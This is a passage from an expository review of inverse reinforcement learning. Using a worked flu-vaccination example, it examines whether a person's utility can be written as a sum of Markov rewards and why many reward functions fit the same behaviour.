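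Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assume the notational claim. The scientific purpose that Ng and Russell gave for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* rests on the psychological claim. Ruiz-Serra and Harré come close to the psychological claim when they call an agent's reward function "the driver of its behaviour" and conclude that it can stand for the agent's desires. Steinhardt and Evans describe the normative ambition. They are interested in IRL because it might eventually let artificial agents much more powerful than any human learn human values and implement them correctly.

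The notational claim can be true while the psychological claim is false. In Miriam's example, the shot has a reward of −1 and flu has a reward of −20. Suppose instead that the shot had a reward of +2, and that she received −3 at the end of the winter if she had been vaccinated. The four histories would still have returns of −1, −21, 0 and −20, so her utility for each history and her preferences among all gambles over them would stay the same. (This is an instance of potential shaping, a way of adjusting rewards that leaves optimal behaviour unchanged.) But the first reward function describes someone who finds the shot a nuisance, and the second describes someone who enjoys it and suffers for it at the end of the winter, so at most one of them can be the function Miriam's mind uses.

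Perhaps neither is. Miriam may go to the clinic each October because she went the October before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people can store the results of earlier experience and act on them out of habit, without representing their values when they act. An observer could still make sense of the habit in terms of her values, and the calculations would still match her behavior.

A model can also predict a person's behaviour accurately while being wrong about what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal should do better, but a small error elsewhere in it could make it do worse.

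The normative claim doesn't follow from the psychological claim either, because the facts about a person's motivation don't determine which machine would serve her best. Suppose that Miriam is afraid of needles, and that the fear lowers her expected return from the shot by 4. Her expected return is then −6 with the shot and −4 without it, so she stays at home. Suppose also that this is exactly how her mind arrives at the decision. A machine that maximised the same function would cancel the appointment. But Miriam might prefer a machine that helped her get over the fear, or one that counted the sore arm and the flu but not the dread. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general point that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

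The normative claim does not depend on the psychological one either. Russell's principles require a machine to realise people's preferences over complete futures, but they do not specify how a brain produces those preferences. Someone could accept the principles and still think that nothing in the brain resembles a reward function.

### Two candidates for utility

Even the notational claim is ambiguous, because two quantities in an MDP could reasonably be called utility. One is the return of a whole history, which is what Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mean. The other is the value of an outcome along the way, such as being vaccinated.

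The choice between them depends on what counts as an outcome. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, as applied to Miriam, the outcomes are the four complete histories, and being vaccinated is a gamble over two of them. De Font-Reaulx defines an outcome more broadly, as a set of possible worlds. His example is the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, which is true in many worlds that differ in other ways. Being vaccinated is an outcome in this sense, since it is true in some worlds where Miriam catches flu and in others where she does not. She can value it like any other outcome, so it has a utility.

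Miriam's vaccination therefore has several numbers attached to it:

| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward on the step at which she gets the shot | −1 |
| Return of a history that includes the shot | −1 or −21 |
| Expected return from getting the shot | −2 |
| Value of the shot compared with going without | +2 |

The last two rows agree. The expected return without the shot is −4, and −2 is better than that by 2. Only the difference matters, since the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. Both rows also follow from the returns in the second row and the risks of flu. The two candidates for utility are compatible because the value of an intermediate outcome is an average over the utilities of the histories that contain it.

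The reward in the first row has the opposite sign from the value, and it matches the return only in the history where nothing else happens. Yet an IRL algorithm is supposed to output the reward function. Read literally, "the reward function is the utility function" is false for Miriam's vaccination, whether we take utility to be the value or the return. The claim is closer to the truth for flu, which comes at the end of her story, because flu has a reward of −20 and also makes any history 20 worse.

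In a single choice with no later consequences, such as picking a dessert, the reward, the return and the value are all the same number, which may explain why the loose wording does so little harm in simple cases. In the economists' models of decisions over time, Q replaces utility in the formula for a single choice, but r is still called "utility".

De Font-Reaulx thinks the mix-up does harm. He equates a standard utility function with value, and he argues that treating it as a reward function confuses what a person finds rewarding with what the person wants all things considered. An algorithm that observes Miriam getting the shot might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and it would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu. He concludes that, strictly speaking, IRL "ends up eliciting human preferences; not the human reward function" that helped produce them.

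This mistake can happen, but the formalism does not make it inevitable. If the observer's model includes flu as a state, with the correct risks of catching it with and without the shot, the equations connect the shot to the flu, and the algorithm infers a separate reward for each. The error arises when the model leaves flu out or the observer fixes the reward for flu at zero. An observer who distinguishes reward from value at least knows to check for this error.

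The two candidates can also lead a machine to act differently. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. The person assigns smoking a positive value, so a machine that took this value as their utility would help them smoke. A machine that instead combined the true risks with the person's utilities for whole histories, including those that end in illness, would advise them to stop. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which the machine should do.

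### The case for the identification

Despite these ambiguities, there are good reasons to describe people's preferences with a reward function. One is that if return is utility, then maximising expected return is maximising expected utility, and IRL researchers can use the methods that statisticians and economists have developed for inferring preferences. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did this by treating IRL as preference elicitation. They generalised Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method so that the observer jointly estimates the agent's reward function and the agent's reliability (the β of Boltzmann rationality).

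A reward function is also compact. Each of Miriam's next ten winters can go in four ways, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories. An unrestricted utility function needs a number for each history. If her utility is a sum of rewards, two numbers are enough, one for the shot and one for flu.

An observer can learn almost nothing from a person's behaviour without restricting which utility functions it considers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that explains this gives apples a higher utility than oranges. Another gives a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases, which doesn't help predict what the person will buy on the next trip to the shop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise reward functions, but they accept that much of the usefulness of reward and utility functions comes from being compact,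 and they think any replacement should be compact too. A bare list of comparisons between possible futures would take enormous space and give little guidance in a new situation.

Another argument is that a reward function transfers, meaning that it still applies when circumstances change. Steinhardt and Evans add that machines and people have different bodies and tools. A self-driving car cannot easily copy a driver from the 1930s, and software would never perform most of the actions that people perform in books and videos. Human behaviour can still be evidence of what people want, and a machine can pursue the same ends by other means.

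Rawat and Rust report an experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained to imitate demonstrations failed completely. An ant with a reward function that the researchers had separated from the conditions of training developed a new crawling gait. The proof behind this method applies only when each action has only one possible outcome and rewards depend only on the state, so it would not cover Miriam, whose flu is a matter of chance. The experiment also provides no evidence about whether people have reward functions of this kind.

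Evidence about people comes from economics. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) studied people who read or watch stories in instalments and decide each time whether the next episode is worth the cost of access. They included the chapters' text in the state and fixed the reward for quitting at zero. According to Rawat and Rust, a model of this type, fitted to the control group in a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This strongly supports using reward functions to forecast choices in a new situation, at least when the choices are narrow and people make them often.

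The last advantage is that a reward function gives a machine a well-posed goal. A machine that acts for someone has to compare options that the person never considered, so it needs a standard for comparing them. That standard must be able to differ from what the person does, because otherwise nothing they did could count as a mistake, and the machine couldn't help them do better. In their experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis inferred the preferences of an agent with imperfect behaviour, then computed the best policy for those preferences. By the agent's own preferences, this policy did better than the agent had. A machine could do the same for Miriam if her missed appointments were mistakes.

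### Utility as a summary of choice

Economists can defend utility against most psychological objections by saying that it was never meant to describe anything in the mind. De Font-Reaulx himself accepts that in microeconomics a utility function merely represents a preference ranking numerically. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences", and use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to represent them with numbers.

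On this view, people act *as if* they were maximising utility. Light passing from air into water takes a quicker route than nearby ones without comparing them. Miriam's choices may likewise fit the numbers −1 and −20 even if she has no such numbers in her head. Ruiz-Serra and Harré start from a similar idea, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. An observer taking this stance predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of.

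If utility is only a summary of choice, it is hard to object to equating human reward with utility. An inferred reward function and a utility function then represent the same preferences, and the habit-driven Miriam is not a counterexample. De Font-Reaulx's objection that a utility function cannot record *why* she values being vaccinated is also somewhat weaker, because on this view the function is not meant to explain her preferences.

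But the defence abandons the psychological claim and leaves the normative claim without support. There is an obvious reason for a machine to increase utility if utility measures how well someone's life is going. If it instead summarises what they choose, we need a further reason to think that people are better off when they get what they would choose. Economists have long disagreed over which of these utility is, a dispute that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace to papers from 1953 by Robert Strotz and John Harsanyi.

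The defence is also hard to reconcile with the argument from transfer, because a summary of past choices need not predict new ones. The observer who gave Miriam a reward of +2 for the shot and nothing for flu summarised her choice perfectly but made the wrong forecast for the mild winter. Rawat and Rust's kind of economics is meant to infer the preferences and beliefs underneath behaviour "rather than simply summarizing" it, in order to make such forecasts.

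On an intermediate view, a forecaster needs one set of numbers that fits Miriam's choices under a range of risks, including risks she has not yet faced, but Miriam does not have to calculate anything. She could choose out of habit, on her doctor's advice or by a rough rule of thumb, as long as she gets the shot when the risk of flu is 20% and skips it when the risk is 4%.

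## When preferences can be written as a sum of rewards

A person's utility for a history can be written as the sum of the rewards along it exactly when their preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of them come from von Neumann and Morgenstern and give a utility for each whole history. The fifth lets that utility be split into a reward for each step, and some ordinary human preferences violate it.

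### Utility over whole histories

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern a person's preferences among gambles:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
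- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate independence with food. Suppose two coins have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Under independence, someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads.

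By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when a utility function represents them. To build the function for Miriam, the proof assigns utility 1 to her best history, no shot and no flu, and utility 0 to her worst, having the shot and then catching flu. By continuity, there is some break-even probability p at which she is indifferent between a certain "shot, no flu" and a gamble with probability p of the best history and 1 − p of the worst. That p is the utility of "shot, no flu". With the costs used so far, it is 20/21, or about 0.95, and the utility of "no shot, then flu" is 1/21, or about 0.05. Independence then makes the utility of any gamble the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

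Only the scale and origin are arbitrary. Once the best and worst histories have their numbers, her preferences determine all the rest.

### A reward that depends on the whole past

The theorem treats each history as an indivisible outcome, whereas a reward belongs to a single step. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal.

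If the signal may depend on the entire past, the hypothesis follows at once from the four axioms, as Bowling and colleagues point out. Let h be the history so far and t the next step, and write h·t for the history with that step added. Then define the reward as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Adding these rewards along a history cancels every intermediate term. The sum is the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history, which we can set to zero.

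In this sense the notational claim is true of anyone who satisfies the four axioms, but it is hardly worth making, because Miriam's reward for having the shot in her tenth winter could depend on everything that happened in the previous nine. Reward functions would then lose the compactness that made them attractive. IRL normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the present step, so the claim to test is that a person's utility is a sum of Markov rewards.

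### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues identified the extra condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It is easiest to follow without discounting, when γ = 1. Suppose the step t is a tedious hour at the clinic, h₁ is a healthy winter and h₂ is a winter with flu. Miriam can choose between two coin tosses:

- On heads she gets the hour at the clinic and then a healthy winter. On tails she gets a winter with flu.
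- On heads she gets a healthy winter. On tails she gets the hour at the clinic and then a winter with flu.

Both tosses give her a 50% chance of the tedious hour and a 50% chance of flu. They differ only in whether the hour comes before a winter with flu or a winter without it, and the axiom requires her to be indifferent between them. If the hour has a reward of −1 and flu has a reward of −20, each toss is worth −10.5. But if the hour has a reward of −3 when she is about to be ill, the second toss is worth −11.5, so she prefers the first and violates the axiom.

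With discounting, an extra step at the start also delays everything after it, which makes the later events count for less. The axiom compensates by changing the odds. The history that begins with t gets a probability of 1/(1 + γ) and the other gets γ/(1 + γ):

[1/(1+γ)] (t·h₁) + [γ/(1+γ)] h₂ ∼ [1/(1+γ)] (t·h₂) + [γ/(1+γ)] h₁

∼ means the person is indifferent. With γ = 0.9, the odds are 10 to 9, and both of Miriam's gambles are worth −10.

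The result is the Markov reward theorem. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that the empty history has a utility of zero and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying this equation step by step gives the familiar return. To prove the main part, let h₂ be the empty history, and let r(t) be the utility of the history containing only t. Replacing each side of the indifference with its expected utility and multiplying by 1 + γ then gives the equation. Bowling and colleagues have published a computer-checked version of the proof.

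The discount here can vary from step to step between 0 and 1. A discount of 0 ends an episode, because later rewards don't count, and a discount of 1 at every step gives a plain sum of rewards.

The preferences determine γ, and they determine r except for its unit. The zero point of r is fixed because the empty history has a utility of zero. Potential shaping gave Miriam two reward functions with the same returns, one with −1 for the shot and the other with +2, but they differ over a history that stops straight after the shot, which is bad under the first and good under the second. The theorem assumes that we know her preferences about such fragments. An observer who only watches her choices never sees these preferences, which is one reason why many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

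### Stronger and weaker conditions

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reached closely related results in stages. They added one of three axioms, each stronger than the one before, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four:

| Added axiom | Rough meaning | Utility of a history |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past never changes which future the person prefers | u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
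| Additivity | The past does not change how strongly she prefers it either | u(t·h) = r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

Under memorylessness, each step has a multiplier m as well as a reward. For example, every gain and loss after a serious diagnosis might count half as much. Bowling and colleagues proved that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ may exceed 1, and to additivity if γ is always 1.

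Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the final position counts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast chess with gymnastics, where the whole performance matters. Path-obliviousness doesn't suit Miriam, because it would mean that a bout of flu didn't matter as long as she had fully recovered by spring.

They also warn users of IRL that a reward function may not adequately capture a person's preferences unless those preferences satisfy additivity as well as the original four axioms.

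Pitis had earlier asked, in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), whether rational preferences require a fixed discount. In the paper's main example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a low path worth 100, a middle path worth 0 and a high path worth 50. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back. These values and the ones Pitis gives to four routes with jumps look reasonable, but no fixed discount can reproduce them all if there is one state per path. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the other routes make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, so the low path wrongly ranks below the middle one.

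Pitis derived a more flexible form from seven axioms, in which the discount depends on the state and action and can temporarily exceed 1. Some fixed-discount model always gives the best policy its correct value, but it can give worse policies the wrong values. An observer of a perfect agent might never notice the error, but it would affect a machine that had to compare second-best options. As for real people, Pitis quotes a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which concluded that discounted additive utility "has little empirical support".

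### Goals about patterns of behaviour

Some people care about how their actions fit together. A driver on private roads, for example, might be happy to keep left everywhere or to keep right everywhere, but not want to switch. If the state records only which road the driver is on, no Markov reward makes these two consistent policies better than all the others. If both are optimal, then left and right are both optimal on every road, and so is any mixture of them.

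Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward function can express some goals of each of three kinds: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories. One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction. Another, which they compare to the logical function XOR, is an agent that should take a different action in each of two states.

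*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact test for whether a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward. The set passes only if we can list permitted actions for each state so that the set contains every policy that uses only permitted actions, and no others. The driver fails this test, and so does anyone whose single best policy is to play rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability.

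Abel and colleagues also measured how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These percentages are weak evidence about people, whose goals are not random sets of policies. More importantly for IRL, they also proved that a goal can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. This limits the argument that a reward function is worth learning because it transfers to new environments.

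In the framework of Bowling and colleagues, the driver's preferences violate temporal γ-indifference, because the better side on the next road depends on the side chosen on the last one. Markov rewards are also only one way to state a goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare eleven ways and rate eight as more expressive than Markov rewards. Markov rewards remain standard largely because they are easy to compute with. The three cases below are more familiar than the driver's, and each can be repaired with one of the more expressive alternatives.

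### Keeping a promise

In the mild winter, Miriam should skip the shot, because skipping has an expected loss of 0.8 and having it has an expected loss of 1.2. But suppose she promised her sister in September that she would have it, and breaking the promise would add a loss of 3. Skipping now has an expected loss of 3.8, so she goes to the clinic.

The promise changes her past but not her risks or options. The theorem's equation holds only if making the promise multiplies the shot's advantage over her other option by γ. That advantage is −0.4 without the promise and 2.6 with it, so γ would have to be −6.5, but the theorem allows only values from 0 to 1.

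If the observer's states leave out the promise, her behaviour is misleading. She has the shot when it lowers her risk of flu by only 3 percentage points, so flu seems to be at least 33⅓ times as bad for her as the shot, but the true ratio is 20.

We can fix this by including in the state whether Miriam has a promise to keep. The −3 is then an ordinary reward for skipping the shot in a state where she has promised to have it. A reward machine does the same thing more compactly. It has a few modes, each with its own reward function, and rules for switching between them when certain events happen. Miriam's would need one mode for when she has made a promise and one for when she has not.

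*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express the XOR goal, which Markov rewards cannot express. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or until something else does, can also express it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest both as ways of representing human preferences that extend over time.

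Adding facts to the state makes the model larger. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so tracking ten separate promises can multiply it by 1,024. The observer also has to know in advance which facts matter, and a recording of Miriam at the clinic would not show what she said to her sister in September.

Pitis gives a general method for the repair, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and leave the person with the same preferences about everything that could follow. This always removes the dependence on the past, but it may require uncountably many states even when the original model had only a few. The notational claim is therefore very hard to refute, because its defender can keep enlarging the state until it contains the whole past. Whether the claim is useful depends on how much of the past the state must include to capture a person's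 preferences.

### Risk and running totals

Suppose Miriam is on a quiz show, and her utility is the square root of the total she takes home. She can have 40 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100. Her choice depends on what she has already won:

| Already won | Utility of the sure 40 | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.32 | 5.00 | Sure 40 |
| 100 | 11.83 | 12.07 | Gamble |

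Miriam switches between the sure 40 and the gamble when her winnings reach 22.5. If the state leaves out her winnings, no Markov reward can reproduce this switch, because each option's expected reward would stay fixed and she would always choose the same one. She still satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, since she maximises the expected value of a utility function, and breaks only the fifth axiom. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's collector of gold coins, whose utility was the logarithm of the total, is another example.

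*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) adds attitudes to risk to IRL. In its model, a person maximises the expected value of U(r₁ + r₂ + …), where r describes the task and U describes the person's attitude to risk. Reward and utility are therefore explicitly different functions. If U is linear, the model reduces to ordinary IRL, and if every outcome is certain, U does not affect behaviour.

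The researchers asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at different running totals in a five-step problem with money at stake. Ten gave answers that depended on the total. The sample is small, and asking about different totals may have encouraged people to take them into account, but theories of risk predict this pattern.

Planning for such a person requires the running total as part of the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues call this total the stock in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). After each reward, they add the reward to the stock and divide the sum by γ, which keeps past and future amounts in comparable units. They proved that for many goals that depend on the whole distribution of returns, the state and the stock together are enough to choose the best action. Their examples include avoiding the worst outcomes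 and keeping a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature.

When the state includes her total winnings, Miriam's utility is again a sum of rewards, each equal to the change in the square root of that total. But a prize of 40 is worth 6.32 to her at the start and only 1.83 once she has won 100. These rewards mix what she is trying to get with how she feels about risk. Lazzati and Metelli keep the two apart because this makes a person's intentions easier to understand and their choices in new situations easier to predict.

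The repair can take a lot of computation here too, because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, although rounding the totals keeps that number manageable. Even if the observer already knows r, behaviour in a single environment is usually consistent with many possible functions U, some of which give wrong predictions in other environments.

### Random choice and independence

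Boltzmann rationality, the usual model of human choice in IRL, separately conflicts with the independence axiom. The soft Bellman equations give Miriam's original decision a value of −1.87. If her choice were treated as a gamble, independence would make its value the average of her options' values, weighted by how likely she is to choose each, which is −2.24. The soft Bellman equations add the entropy of her choice, 0.37, to that average.

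In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) removes the conflict by separating chance from choice. Independence applies to chance events, such as whether Miriam catches flu, while other axioms govern her choices. One requires that the relative odds of two actions not depend on what else is available. Another, which Pitis admits is strong, requires that how often the agent picks an option depend only on how much worse off the agent would be without it. Together the axioms lead to exactly the Boltzmann formula and the soft Bellman equations. The 0.37 is then the value of being able to choose rather than having the same odds imposed from outside.

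Pitis proposes these axioms as a standard for designing artificial agents, not as a description of people. He also notes that they are unsuitable when options are very similar. For example, if a second, identical clinic opened next door, the formula would raise Miriam's probability of getting the shot from 88% to 94%, though nothing she cares about would have changed.

### Values with no common scale

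The completeness axiom allows someone to be indifferent between two options but not to find them incomparable. Bowling and colleagues contrast an apple and a banana, which someone might like equally, with virtues such as justice and mercy, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed as possibly incomparable.

Suppose Miriam has to choose between a good job abroad and staying near her ailing father, and cannot say that either is better. A slightly higher salary would decide it if she were indifferent, but she remains just as torn. No utility function can represent this. If the two options had equal utilities, the higher salary would make her prefer the job, and if they had unequal utilities, she would have preferred one from the start.

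One repair is to replace the single reward with a vector, with one number for her career and another for her family. An option is then better only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention utilities that are intervals. The job might be worth between 40 and 60 and staying between 45 and 65. She prefers one option only if the ranges do not overlap, so here she has no preference. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) showed that a vector of Markov rewards can also single out any set of acceptable policies, apart from degenerate cases.

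The drawback of this repair is that the model often doesn't identify a best option. A machine acting for Miriam could rule out options that are worse for both her career and her family, but it would have no basis for choosing among the rest. It could ask her, but she doesn't know either. Watching what she does wouldn't help, because she will eventually either take the job or stay, and a standard IRL algorithm will treat that choice as evidence of a preference even if she simply had to pick one.

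Other people can rank every option but refuse to trade some values against others. A parent might say that any reduction in the danger to a child matters more than any amount of money. These preferences satisfy completeness but break continuity, because no gamble that includes the danger is exactly as good as a safe but poorer life. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) proved that dropping continuity also leads to vectors of rewards, but with a strict order of priority, so each number matters only when all the earlier ones are tied. If there is one infinitely bad outcome and the other axioms hold, two numbers are enough, one for safety and one for everything else.

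Utility can still be a sum over steps in this system, with vectors replacing single numbers and a matrix replacing the discount. But few people live by such a ranking, because money would matter only between options that were exactly equally safe. A parent who drives a child to a birthday party accepts a little danger for the sake of some fun.

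## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Suppose Miriam meets every condition an observer could ask for. Her utility is a sum of Markov rewards, she knows the true risks of flu, and she is Boltzmann-rational with a β that the observer knows. Suppose also that the observer has unlimited data, and so knows the exact probability of each of her actions in every state. Even then the observer cannot work out her reward function, because many other reward functions would produce exactly the same behaviour. This is called partial identifiability. (An observer who also has to infer β or her beliefs faces more ambiguity still.)

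### What choices reveal

The soft Bellman equations show which part of the reward is missing. For any β, the probability of an action is

π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives (1/β) log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). By definition, Q(s, a) is r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where the average runs over the states that action a may lead to. Substituting this and rearranging gives

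r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that V can be any function of the state. If we choose any values for V and calculate r from the formula, then Q(s, a) equals V(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s). Summing exp(βQ(s, a)) over the actions gives exp(βV(s)), because the action probabilities sum to 1. V therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equation for r, so r produces the observed policy.

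Choices determine the difference in value between two actions in the same state, because V(s) cancels. This is how Miriam's 88% gave a difference of 2. But each Q combines an immediate reward with the value of what follows, and her choices do not show how much of the difference comes from immediate reward and how much from what follows.

Cao and colleagues also count how many unknowns a policy leaves. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

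Miriam's winter has three states: October, when she chooses, then either flu or good health. If we set V to 0 for good health, two values remain to be chosen. With β and γ both equal to 1, four of the possible choices are:

| V in October | V with flu | Reward for the shot | Reward for skipping | Reward for flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.87 | −20 | −1 | 0 | −20 |
| 2.13 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.13 | −2.13 | 0 |
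| 6.13 | +20 | +5 | 0 | +20 |

Every row predicts that Miriam gets the shot 88% of the time. The top row has her true rewards, and the row where V is zero is the empty solution that GenPQR starts from. In the bottom row she enjoys having flu, but she enjoys injections enough to have the shot anyway.

### Rewards A and B

Call the true rewards, −1 for the shot and −20 for flu, reward A. Call the rewards in the next row, +2 for the shot and 0 for flu, reward B. They differ in more than how they divide a total among the steps. Under B, Miriam's four histories have returns of 2, 2, 0 and 0, so she doesn't care whether she catches flu. Her choices therefore leave her utility for whole histories undetermined, as well as her rewards. (B is the mistake that de Font-Reaulx warns about.)

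A and B make different predictions once the risks change. Suppose Miriam has just recovered from this year's strain and knows that she is immune. Under A, the shot is now only a nuisance, with an expected return of −1 against 0 for skipping it, so she gets it with probability 0.27. Under B, nothing relevant has changed, so the probability is still 0.88.

Her choices in ordinary winters cannot change the odds between A and B, however many winters an observer sees. But the probability that she declines the shot while immune is 0.73 under A and 0.12 under B. If she does decline it, an observer who began with even odds should now give A a probability of about 86%. A second refusal in another immune winter would raise it to 97%.

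### Why shaping survives a change in the risks

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ assigns a number to every state. Each state's potential is added on entering and subtracted on leaving, so in the discounted sum over a history, only the potentials of the first and last states remain. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP.

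Take reward A and let Φ be −4 in October, −20 with flu and 0 otherwise. The shaped rewards now depend on the outcome of each action:

| Step | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Shot, stays healthy | +3 |
| Shot, catches flu | −17 |
| Skips, stays healthy | +4 |
| Skips, catches flu | −16 |
| Has flu | 0 |

Flu itself no longer carries a penalty, but the step into it does. The return of each of the four histories is 4 higher than before, so Miriam's preferences among gambles are the same whatever the risks. If she is immune, she chooses between returns of +3 and +4 and has the shot 27% of the time, as she does under A.

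B replaces the rewards for each action with their average. The average is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−17) = 2 for the shot and 0.80 × 4 + 0.20 × (−16) = 0 for skipping it. In an ordinary winter, this doesn't change Miriam's choice, which depends only on expected returns. But the averages are calculated from the 5% and 20% risks, so when Miriam becomes immune, B still has 2 and 0, although the correct averages are now 3 and 4.

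Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this second operation S′-redistribution. It covers any change to the rewards for an action's possible outcomes that keeps their average the same. They proved that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The result holds for both the original Boltzmann model and maximum causal entropy.

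The term "potential shaping" can mislead here, because *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use it for adding c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to a reward that depends only on the state and action. That expression contains an average over next states, so adding it turns A directly into B, but the equivalence may not hold if the risks change. *Fast Rates* proves that, with fixed transition probabilities, this is the only ambiguity apart from rewards for events that never happen, even when states and actions are continuous.

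A reward function can redistribute reward much more extremely than B does. Suppose Miriam gets +10 for a shot followed by good health and −230 for a shot followed by flu. The average is −2, the expected return of the shot under A. If she still gets −20 when she skips the shot and catches flu, she behaves as before in an ordinary winter, but once immune she would almost never miss an appointment. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, we can choose any expected rewards for the new one and find a reward function that produces them and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the next state. Without that dependence, the observer has only one unknown per state, but A and B show that this is enough for different reward functions to fit the same behaviour.

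### What other evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out the same kind of equivalence class for many sources of evidence, assuming unlimited data and a fixed environment. Some of their results are:

| Evidence | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational choice probabilities | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
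| Preferences among gambles over whole histories | Potential shaping and the unit of measurement |
| Noisy comparisons between whole histories | Potential shaping |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of any length | Nothing |

In every row, the rewards for steps that cannot occur are also unknown. For gambles and comparisons over whole histories, the potential must be the same in every starting state.

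The row on gambles describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function. Someone who knew all of Miriam's preferences among gambles could rule out B, because she would pay to avoid flu. They still could not tell whether the shot has a reward of −1, or of +2 followed by a loss of 3 at the end of the winter. Behaviour under one set of risks therefore contains less information than a utility function, which contains less than a reward function. Even if the notational claim is right and reward is utility, someone who has observed only ordinary winters has not identified it.

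Comparisons between fragments do determine the reward, because they include questions such as whether the hour at the clinic, with nothing after it, is better than no hour at all. The noise in the answers must follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, so that the frequency of each answer shows how much better one fragment is. Error-free answers would show only which fragment is better.

Ambiguity matters only if it affects what the observer wants to do. An observer who wants a good policy for the next ordinary winter can use either A or B, since the shot is the best choice under both. Skalse and colleagues found that most of their sources contain enough information for this purpose, as long as the environment stays the same. They also proved that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each rules out reward functions that the other allows. But in a single environment, most sources allow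 much the same reward functions, so they suggest looking at several environments instead.

### When the reward can be identified

Cao and colleagues proved that people's policies in two environments are often enough to determine their reward function up to an added constant. This holds if the people share the same reward function and the environments have sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors.

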